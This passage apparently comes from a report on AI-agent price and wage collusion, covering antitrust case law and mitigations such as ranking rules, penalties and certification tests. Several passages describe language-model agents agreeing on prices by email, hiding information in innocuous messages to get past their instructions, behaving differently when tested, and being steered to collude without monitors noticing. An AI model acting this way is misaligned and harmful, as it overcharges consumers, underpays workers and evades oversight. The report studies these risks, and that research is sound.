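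The Third Circuit was also struck that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. A casino-hotel has a special reason to fill its rooms, since guests gamble, so keeping prices high while rooms stood empty seemed to the judges to make sense only if rivals did the same. They could think of "no other explanation". That seems too strong, because room revenue rose by about 19 percent on those figures and, according to the court's own footnote, gambling had fallen from about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019. A hotel that depended less on gamblers would have had less reason to fill rooms cheaply. The hotels can still make this argument, because the ruling only lets the guests gather evidence.

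Lawyers disagree about how far the two courts conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's ruling as a break with the Ninth Circuit's, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, describe only a potential conflict. Most of the difference in outcome comes from the allegations, since the Ninth Circuit was considering neither an alleged agreement nor pooled data. But the courts also differ in attitude. Holland & Knight (2026) complain that the Third Circuit relied on general suspicions about pricing algorithms that the guests had never alleged, which would make such cases easier to bring. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects instead to the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which it argues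 would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny altogether. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court refused to take it in April 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled.

The same reasoning applies to pay. Suppose the two hospitals in the remote town buy the same salary software. If it bases each hospital's recommendations on that hospital's own records and public job adverts, the hospitals are in a similar position to the Las Vegas hotels. If each hospital gives it unpublished salaries and vacancies, knows that the other does too, and nearly always pays what it recommends, nurses could make the same argument as the plaintiffs in the Atlantic City case.

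A vendor that retrains a language model on all its customers' results, as in Cao and Hu's model, falls somewhere in between. It never shows one employer another's data, but its recommendations come to reflect the data of both. Neither court had to decide whether this retraining counts as pooling.

### Landlords' rents and insurers' payments

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, the largest American vendor of rent-setting software, in 2024 and settled with it in November 2025. Under the proposed settlement, the software may no longer use competitors' unpublished data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and may not use it to estimate local effects in any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

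The settlement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing. Common Dreams calls it "corporate-friendly" and quotes an antitrust advocate who dismissed it. But it does address the risk of collusion through training data. A model trained on old data learns little about what a rival is charging today, although it could still learn how rivals tend to react.

For employers, the most relevant American case concerns MultiPlan, a company that advises health insurers on what to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. The insurers are buyers, so a cartel among them would push payments down. Doctors and hospitals allege that competing insurers give MultiPlan their claims data, know that the others do the same, and follow its recommendations instead of setting payments independently. In June 2025 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the claims to proceed. If the allegations hold up, workers could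 use the same theory against employers that buy pay recommendations from one vendor.

In all of these cases, people signed contracts with a vendor and, according to the plaintiffs, knew that rivals had done so too. None of the cases is about agents that learned alone. Plaintiffs look for the agreement in the contracts, the data and the sales talk. Candelon (2026), in *The ghost cartel*, observes that collusion through a shared vendor, or hub, is the only kind of algorithmic collusion that regulators have managed to reach. Candelon's main real-world example of collusion without a hub is the German petrol stations, but many of them bought software from one company, so they may have had a hub as well.

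### Rules for workers' pay

In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal competition law, issued joint guidelines on business practices that affect workers. The agencies warn that agreements between employers to fix pay or not to recruit each other's staff can be crimes. Employers can also break the law by exchanging pay information through a third party, including one that uses an algorithm, even if they are free to depart from its recommendations.

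The agencies had argued the same about selling prices. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they told courts that rivals can break Section 1 by using a common algorithm for their starting prices even if their final prices differ. They also argued that a vendor's proposal for joint action can become an agreement once competitors accept it by signing up. But guidelines and briefs don't bind judges, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the Las Vegas case despite hearing these arguments.

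California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, is the broadest of the new state laws. It covers common pricing algorithms, defined as methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private, to influence a price or other commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

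AB 325 applies to prices and terms in general, not only to what consumers pay, so it appears to cover software that sets wages. But it still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and two employers whose agents separately learned to pay a wage of 20 would not have conspired or coerced anyone. New York's 2025 law is stricter because it bans certain software outright, but it applies only to residential rents.

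The FTC has also begun to look at pay set by software. It asked Delta, Uber, Target and about six other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' compensation, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. An employer that tailors pay to each worker without help from rivals isn't colluding, so the FTC could find a lot of low pay without finding collusion.

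### Agents that write to each other

Some of the language models that ran vending machines for Andon Labs emailed each other and agreed on minimum prices. If employees had sent those emails, a prosecutor would need little other evidence to prove price fixing. No court seems to have decided whether software can make such an agreement for a firm whose managers knew nothing about it.

American contract law suggests that a deal between two firms' AI agents can count as an agreement between the firms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of it or reviewed the terms. A firm that can enforce a deal its agent made with a supplier would have a hard time disowning a deal the same agent made with a rival. The phrase "conscious commitment" is difficult to apply to agents,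 however, because courts developed it for people. A judge could find the commitment in the firm's decision to let the agent negotiate, or could require that some person knew about the deal.

European law came closer to the question in a case the Court of Justice decided in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies used a shared booking system, and its operator sent them a message announcing that online discounts would be capped at 3 percent. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it distanced itself. But proof that the operator had sent the message wasn't enough by itself to show that an agency had read it.

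Because liability can depend on what a firm knew, the use of agents leaves a gap in the law. Suppose one hospital's agent proposes to another's that both keep pay at $100,000, and nobody at either hospital reads the exchange. A hospital that logs and reviews its agent's messages gains knowledge that could make it liable, while one that never looks can claim ignorance. Courts could close the gap by treating the firm as knowing whatever its agent received.

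Rejected proposals, such as Claude Fable 5's invitations to GPT-5.5, are not agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The FTC has nevertheless acted against invitations to collude under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement.

Agents might also hide what they tell each other. The CMA cites experiments in which AI agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. A legal test that depends on finding the messages will work less well against agents that can do this.

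### Agents that only watch

Most experiments in this field study agents that can communicate only through their prices, which is where Section 1 and Article 101 are least useful. The FTC could try Section 5. But when it used that law in the 1980s against makers of petrol additives that had adopted similar pricing practices without an agreement, an appeals court overturned its order. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or at least of the lack of an independent business reason. A firm whose software adopted a pricing practice because it was profitable would seem to have such a reason.

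A pending case will test how Section 5 applies to software that predicts rivals' prices. According to Candelon, the FTC accuses Amazon of using a tool called Project Nessie to identify products where competitors would follow a price increase, raise those prices, and keep them up once the others had matched. The agency puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion. Amazon disputes this and says it dropped the tool years ago. The FTC says Amazon designed the tool to raise prices this way, so even a victory for the agency would do little to clarify how Section 5 applies to an agent that was told only to earn profit.

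Europe has another route in Article 102, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Several firms can hold such a position together, and the European Commission (2026), in its September guidelines, confirms that they can do so through tacit coordination, with no agreement or other link between them. Four conditions matter:

- The firms can easily arrive at a shared idea of how to coordinate.
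- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- A credible response deters each from deviating.
- Outside competitors and customers can't upset the arrangement.

The European Commission expects algorithms to make the first two conditions easier to meet. Software from platforms or other third parties may help firms coordinate even when their costs or market shares differ, and AI may let them monitor each other in markets that used to be opaque. The Commission concedes that it has rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination but thinks algorithms may lead it to do so more often.

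The third condition closely resembles enforced collusion. An authority has to show a credible means of deterrence, which can be a return to normal competition, but doesn't have to prove that anyone made or carried out a threat. For software, a forced-deviation test might establish this. Sellers using GPT-5.2 could meet the condition because it matched forced price cuts. Frick's PPO programs would fail it because they ignored their rivals' prices, even though their customers also overpay.

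Even then, the firms would not have broken the law just by coordinating. Article 102 prohibits abuse of dominance, not dominance itself, and the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors. If the two hospitals met all four conditions as employers of nurses, the Commission could act against them for jointly keeping out a staffing agency that offered better pay. To challenge the low pay itself, it would have to use the treaty's separate ban on unfair purchase prices and show what a fair wage would have been. That raises Turner's objection to courts setting wages again.

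Britain's system is better suited to the problem. In a market investigation, the CMA can remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Its predecessor used this power in 2014, when it found that cement producers were coordinating, made one of them sell a plant, and restricted the publication of sales data and price announcements. The remedies apply only to the future and don't include fines, so firms keep what they earned in the meantime. But the CMA can order changes to data, software or market structure without having to attribute intent to a program.

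### Proposals to close the gap

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms directly. He argues that courts look for communication between people because they can't see the strategies in managers' heads. But an authority could inspect a program's strategy by reading its code, or by feeding it different market histories and observing what it does. The authority could then ban programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones.

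The forbidden reaction is hard to define because ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. A ban would have to permit that response and forbid a much larger one, with a threshold that depends on each market's demand. It would also miss programs that reach cartel-like outcomes without reacting to rivals. Brown and MacKay's simpler ban on all software that responds to competitors' prices needs no threshold but would stop shops from matching a rival's discount.

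For wages, both bans would also deter some raises. A colluding employer punishes a rival's raise by paying its own workers more, and a competitive program may also raise pay in response, but by less. A law against reacting to rivals' pay would forbid both kinds of raise, and a law against reacting too strongly would penalise the employer whose workers gained the most. Regulators would have to argue that pay would be higher in the long run if no employer feared retaliation.

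In the United States, such a ban may also violate the right to free speech. New York's rent law covers any software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other ...", as quoted by Newsday. RealPage sued, and in 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement of part of the law until the case is decided. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to prove that the law regulates protected speech. The state has asked the court to reconsider. May (2026) reports in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* that the state's attorney general had warned in January that RealPage's argument would weaken competition law generally. An agent that sets prices itself doesn't advise anyone, so a ban limited to such agents might be easier to defend.

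Another proposal would make a firm liable if it could have foreseen that its agent would produce a cartel-like outcome, whether or not anyone agreed to it. This resembles the law on defective products, and it would stop firms from profiting by not checking what their agents do. It would also cover every mechanism that leads to such an outcome, including learning errors that a ban on punishment would not cover.

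But a firm often can't foresee the outcome, because it also depends on its rivals' agents. In Lee's pricing experiments, sellers using Claude kept profits high when they competed only with each other, but profits were much lower in markets they shared with sellers using DeepSeek or GPT. A seller that chose Claude without knowing what its competitors used could not have predicted which kind of market it was entering. Judges would also need to know the competitive benchmark to decide whether the outcome was cartel-like. An employer in a remote town may pay little because its workers have nowhere else to go, and it might face a lawsuit for a wage it would have set anyway. Foreseeability seems more workable where a firm knew that its main rivals used the same agent and published tests had shown that copies of it keep prices high.

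A less demanding rule would require firms or vendors to test an agent before using it and keep the results for the authorities. The CMA already recommends something like this, including written instructions against collusion for agents built on language models, but firms face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

However, an employer can't test its rivals' agents, and some agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. A failed test also has no clear legal consequence at present, because Section 1 mostly allows the conduct it would reveal, such as a hospital's agent punishing a rival for raising wages. Without a rule about what to do after a failed test, a duty to test would produce paperwork, and firms might be reluctant to test thoroughly for fear of creating evidence against themselves. The duty makes most sense for vendors that supply several competitors, because they can test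 all the agents together and already have reason to worry about the result under the law on shared vendors.

### Who answers for what an agent does

Firms can't escape liability by blaming their software. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control, and holds the firm responsible for what the algorithm does. The Third Circuit quotes a similar test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. Under her test, if a person may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

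These rules determine who is responsible for a violation, not whether one has occurred. An employee can lawfully watch competitors' job adverts and advise against a raise, and so can an agent. Article 102 is more flexible here because an abuse doesn't require intent. The European Commission adds that a dominant firm can be responsible for the acts of third parties, such as its distributors, if they were carrying out a policy the firm decided on and not acting independently.

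When a firm buys its agent from outside, it is less obvious whether the agent is under the firm's "direction or control". The Court of Justice considered a similar question about a human consultant in 2016, in a case about tenders to supply food to Latvian schools. The consultant had prepared bids for three competing suppliers and used one of the bids to calculate the other two. The court held that a supplier is liable for the conduct of an independent consultant in any of three circumstances: the consultant was in fact working under its control, the supplier knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. The third might apply to a road-salt supplier that hands its bidding to a vendor serving all its competitors. Foreseeability is therefore already part of European law, but only where someone has actually coordinated the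 bids.

Vendors can be liable too. The CMA warns that a pricing consultant may break the law by using rivals' confidential information to advise them, or by helping them exchange it. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that sold no chemicals but had organised meetings and collected data for cartels of chemical producers. California's AB 325 applies to both distributors and users of a common pricing algorithm.

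The developer of a general-purpose language model is much further removed. AC-Treuhand knew about the cartels and meant to help them, whereas a company that sells access to a chatbot may not know that two employers use it to set pay. A developer would be harder to excuse if it marketed the model for setting wages and retrained it on competing employers' results.

Individual managers face the least legal risk when an agent learns to collude on its own. In Britain, a company that colludes can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, and individuals can be prosecuted or disqualified as directors. But in America, the Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust cases require proof of intent. A manager who told an agent to maximise profit and never learned how it did so would be very difficult to convict, even if the agent had exchanged messages with a rival's agent.

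## Agent and market designs that reduce the risk

The law can seldom reach agents that collude by watching one another, so it matters whether anyone can make such collusion less likely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several may share a marketplace with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The further agents get from their owner's systems, the more their safety depends on rules and infrastructure that the owner doesn't control. Rival employers' agents belong to different organisations, so no employer can control them all. A labour platform or a town that runs tenders has more options because it sets rules for every agent that takes part.

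### Rankings that reward the better offer

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules a marketplace can use to decide which sellers its customers see. The simple rule shows only the cheapest sellers and breaks ties at random. Competing sellers then cut their prices to cost in order to be seen. Customers have fewer products to choose from, but in theory they still gain if the platform shows more than about 37 percent of sellers.

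Sellers can still collude under this rule if they value future profits enough. If the platform shows only the cheaper seller in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, scaled to 100 customers, the cartel's best price is 1.80 and each seller earns an average of 27.6 per period. A seller that charges slightly less earns about 55 once, then nothing if its rival responds by selling at cost. Colluding is therefore more profitable at any discount factor above 0.5. Customers pay a little less than the usual cartel price of 1.92, but they lose more from having less choice than they save.

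The dynamic rule makes it harder for a cartel to punish a seller that leaves. The seller shown today keeps its place tomorrow unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion. With a cushion of 0.30, a seller that leaves can charge 1.30 indefinitely, because a rival would have to sell below its cost of 1 to displace it. It then earns 28.3 per period, more than its share of the cartel's profit. Leaving is therefore more profitable than staying, however patient the sellers are, and in theory competition for that place drives the price down to cost.

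Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers with a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows the change compared with a platform that displays both sellers to everyone. Consumer surplus is customers' total gain from buying.

| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly different | simple | −7% | −7% |
| Fairly different | dynamic | −18% | +25% |
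| Very similar | simple | −8% | +35% |
| Very similar | dynamic | −15% | +75% |

The figures for the dynamic rule are its best results, obtained when 96 to 99 percent of customers saw only one seller. Johnson and colleagues also tested 10,000 combinations of learning settings with 70 percent of customers seeing only one seller. For the fairly different products, the simple rule helped customers in 13 percent of combinations and the dynamic rule in 68 percent. With three sellers, those shares were 0 and 98 percent. In the published version, Johnson and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that the more effective policies take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally.

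The dynamic rule still lets programs learn, and better-informed programs competed harder. When the programs could also track which seller held the top place, the largest gain in consumer surplus doubled to 50 percent. But if the cushion was too large, a seller could change its price a lot with little effect on its profit, so the programs learned less and prices rose again. The rule has other drawbacks, since a new seller has to beat the current one by more than the cushion, and sellers ranked only on price may cut quality.

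### The same rule for job offers

A labour platform could rank offers by pay. Nobody appears to have simulated this, but the market of Dawid and colleagues is simple enough that the effect can be calculated. If each of the 104 workers sees only the better-paid offer, the two employers' cartel wage rises from 5.2 to 10.4, because a single visible employer must pay that much to attract the workers who like its task least. Each employer earns 1,019 per period on average. Unlike the customers above, workers gain even from the simple rule, because their pay rises by 5.2 while the average worker's dislike of the task increases by the equivalent of only 2.6.

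With a cushion of 10 added, an employer that leaves the cartel can pay 20 and keep the top place, because a rival would have to pay more than the 30 that a worker produces. The employer earns 10 × 104 = 1,040 per period, again more than its share of the cartel's profit.

This works only if the visible employer can hire everyone who applies. A company that posts thousands of small online tasks might be able to, but a clinic with two vacancies can't. The platform would have to show the next offer once the clinic had filled them. It would also need to rank offers by hourly pay, because otherwise employers could pay more per task and make the tasks longer.

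### How the platform earns its money

A platform has little reason to adopt such a rule if its own income depends on high prices. Johnson and colleagues calculated how many extra customers the dynamic rule would have to attract for the platform to break even in the market with fairly different products. For each 1 percent gain in consumer surplus, a platform that takes a share of revenue would need 2 percent more customers, while one that charges a fixed fee per item would need only 0.27 percent more.

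*Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021), a preliminary draft, adds a third Q-learning program to the two that set sellers' prices. This program acts for the platform. It takes both sellers' prices as input and chooses which sellers to show to maximise the platform's income. When the platform received half of the sellers' profits, the program learned to hide any seller that undercut a high price. Undercutting then lost money even before the rival reacted, and prices settled closer to the cartel level than they did without the platform. When the platform received a fee per item, the program learned to hide sellers that raised their prices above the competitive level, and prices fell most of the way to that level.

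Once the programs had settled, the platform hid no one under either fee, so an inspector who looked only at its everyday rankings would find nothing wrong. The inspector would have to force a price cut to see how the platform responds.

Many real marketplaces take a share of revenue, often about 15 percent, a case Courthoud did not simulate. In Johnson and colleagues' market, sellers' prices were below the level that would maximise revenue, so a platform paid this way would prefer higher prices. A labour platform that takes a percentage of pay earns more when wages rise, as long as employers don't hire fewer people, so this kind of fee can work in the workers' favour. In Dawid and colleagues' market, everyone is employed whichever benchmark wage is paid, so a platform charging a flat fee per hire would have no reason to prefer one wage over the other.

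### Telling an agent not to collude

The easiest thing for an employer or seller to change is its agent's instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested several versions of the instructions on a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-seller pricing market, with 20 runs of 300 periods per version. The last two rows show measures that go beyond instructions.

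| Measure | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that the government monitors its behaviour | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Also given a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Fined by a copy of the same model | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Internal activity steered towards competition | 1.49 | 0.01 |

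Telling the agents to avoid collusion reduced profits but raised prices, which left both sellers and customers worse off. Giving the agents the definition of a cartel made this worse. A compliance officer who checked only profits would have wrongly concluded that the instruction worked.

Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result in the same market with a larger DeepSeek model. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, far below the competitive price of 1.47. Model size may explain the difference, since GPT-5.4 also followed such instructions better than the small model did. But the larger model cut prices too far. Two sellers that both charge 1.04 earn about 2 each per period, compared with 22 under ordinary competition. The agents seem to have treated almost any profit margin as a sign of collusion, so the instruction stopped them from pricing sensibly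 as well as from colluding. An employer's agent that made the same mistake would pay workers nearly everything they produce, and the employer would soon remove the instruction.

Instructions can affect how agents compete even when they don't mention collusion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. The agents divided the products between them after two rounds when their instructions were about efficiency, but had only partly specialised after five when the instructions were about dominating the competition. The test was very small, and specialising doesn't necessarily raise prices, but the result supports Jain and Kiran's advice to simulate several versions of the instructions before using an agent.

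### Penalties large enough to matter

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with monitored penalties. Its agents chose quantities of two products in the same market that Lin and colleagues had used. Some agents had no rules, some had a written ban on collusion and market division, and some faced a program that monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs, covering three models and three pairings of different models.

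| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Change in total profit | – | −4% | −16% |

The ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Penalties reduced market division in all six groups of models.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used trial runs to choose the size of the penalties, but they based the design on the condition that penalties deter collusion if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm earns 1,800 per round in a cartel and 1,444 under competition, a gain of 356. The lowest fine, 35 percent of a round's profit, would be 630, so it deters collusion only if the monitor catches the firm at least 57 percent of the time. The highest fine takes the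 whole 1,800 and works if the monitor catches the firm 20 percent of the time.

The copy of the small DeepSeek model that imposed fines had instructions to fine the sellers as little as possible, and its fines came to only a few percent of profit. This probably explains why fines had so little effect on that model.

The reported result may overstate how well monitored penalties work. The monitor punished concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to judge success. Agents could have learned to avoid triggering it without lowering prices by much, and the fines may account for some of the fall in profit. The monitor issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents kept breaking the rules. It also treated simultaneous changes in output as a warning sign, although competing firms change output together when their costs change. A wage monitor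 would similarly have to avoid fining employers that all raise pay because the minimum wage has gone up.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested penalties on prices directly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two sets of instructions from Fish and colleagues. A written warning reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Subtracting expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level when agents had the profit instructions. Adding a third seller that entered at random had the largest effect. But collusion was weak even without any intervention. Only 76 percent of runs with the profit instructions ended above the competitive price, and the average price with the sales instructions was below it.

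A single firm has little reason to penalize its own agent for colluding. If the firm were liable for damages, it could subtract the expected amount from the profit figure it gives the agent, but collusion without an agreement is usually lawful. A platform or an authority would therefore have to impose the penalty, and calculating such damages requires an estimate of the competitive price or wage. A public employer could act as the random entrant by occasionally offering more than the going rate, at taxpayers' expense.

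### What the agent sees and remembers

Hiding rivals' prices from one agent lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' earlier experiments, but hiding wages did not help on the simulated labour platform. An agent that can't see what rivals pay also can't tell, when applications fall, whether a rival has raised pay or fewer people are looking for work. Few employers would accept this disadvantage unless their rivals did too.

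A firm has more reason to choose an agent that can estimate what the firm would have earned at each possible wage, because such agents waste less time experimenting. In simple markets, they also tend to compete. Experience replay also appeals to firms because it improves learning, but it doesn't guarantee competition. Choosing a different model from one's rivals has less predictable effects.

Clearing an agent's memory might end collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), language-model agents were rewarded for colluding in a non-market setting. They mostly kept colluding after the rewards stopped, and penalties didn't reliably stop them. Clearing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. But an employer can clear only its own agent's memory, and that agent would also forget what it had learned about hiring.

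### Testing and steering before release

Tests would reveal many of the weaknesses above. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass such tests to be certified before they make market decisions. Testers would keep the test markets secret and change them often. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level against copies of itself and against rivals known to collude or compete. Low profit alone would not be enough to pass, since the small DeepSeek model had low profits because it charged too much. Changing the agent's instructions would void its certificate.

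Prices and profits alone don't show how an agent would respond to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu trained agents that had nearly identical prices and profits, but only some of them punished a rival for cutting its price. A certificate should therefore include a forced-deviation test, especially if it is meant to show whether collusion would survive undercutting by a rival.

Steering could help agents pass. The same paper compared the model's internal activity at moments that led to higher and lower profits, and used the difference to push the model towards competition while it reasoned. This brought the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The method also worked with three sellers, other price scales and larger models from another family.

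The technique requires access to the model's internals, which firms that rent a model usually don't have. It was also less effective when only some sellers used it. Applying it in the opposite direction raised the profit index to 0.78, and other language models that read the agents' reasoning could not reliably tell the difference. A dishonest vendor could therefore use the same method to increase collusion.

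### What a buyer publishes after a tender

A town that buys road salt may be able to control what its suppliers' agents learn about past bids, even though it can't choose the agents. Changing the auction format is less dependable because different algorithms respond to it differently.

Delaying the publication of bids may not make undercutting a cartel profitable unless the delay lasts years. Suppose the three suppliers from the earlier example bid 130 for contracts that cost them 90, and discover undercutting only when the town publishes the bids. A supplier that bids 129 wins every contract until then. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the town would have to delay publication by about eight and a half years to make undercutting profitable. With six suppliers, the delay would have to be almost four years, because each supplier's share of the cartel's profit is smaller. A shorter delay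 might still make it harder for an agent to learn how its rivals react, but researchers don't seem to have tested this.

What the town publishes may matter more. Simulated bidders without memory competed harder once they knew the lowest bid that would have won, but agents with memory could use the same information to police a cartel. The town could instead publish the average winning price over the past two years, without names. If it buys monthly, one winning bid of 129 instead of 130 would change that average by only 0.04, which the other suppliers could hardly notice. A new supplier would still learn that contracts go for about 130 and that it could profitably bid less.

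Keeping bids secret makes the town less accountable, because losing suppliers and residents can't check that it chose the cheapest valid offer. The town could reduce this problem by sending every bid immediately to the competition authority, which could still screen for cartels, and publishing the individual bids later. Unlike a supplier, the town has a direct financial reason to try this, since it pays up to 40 too much on every rigged contract.
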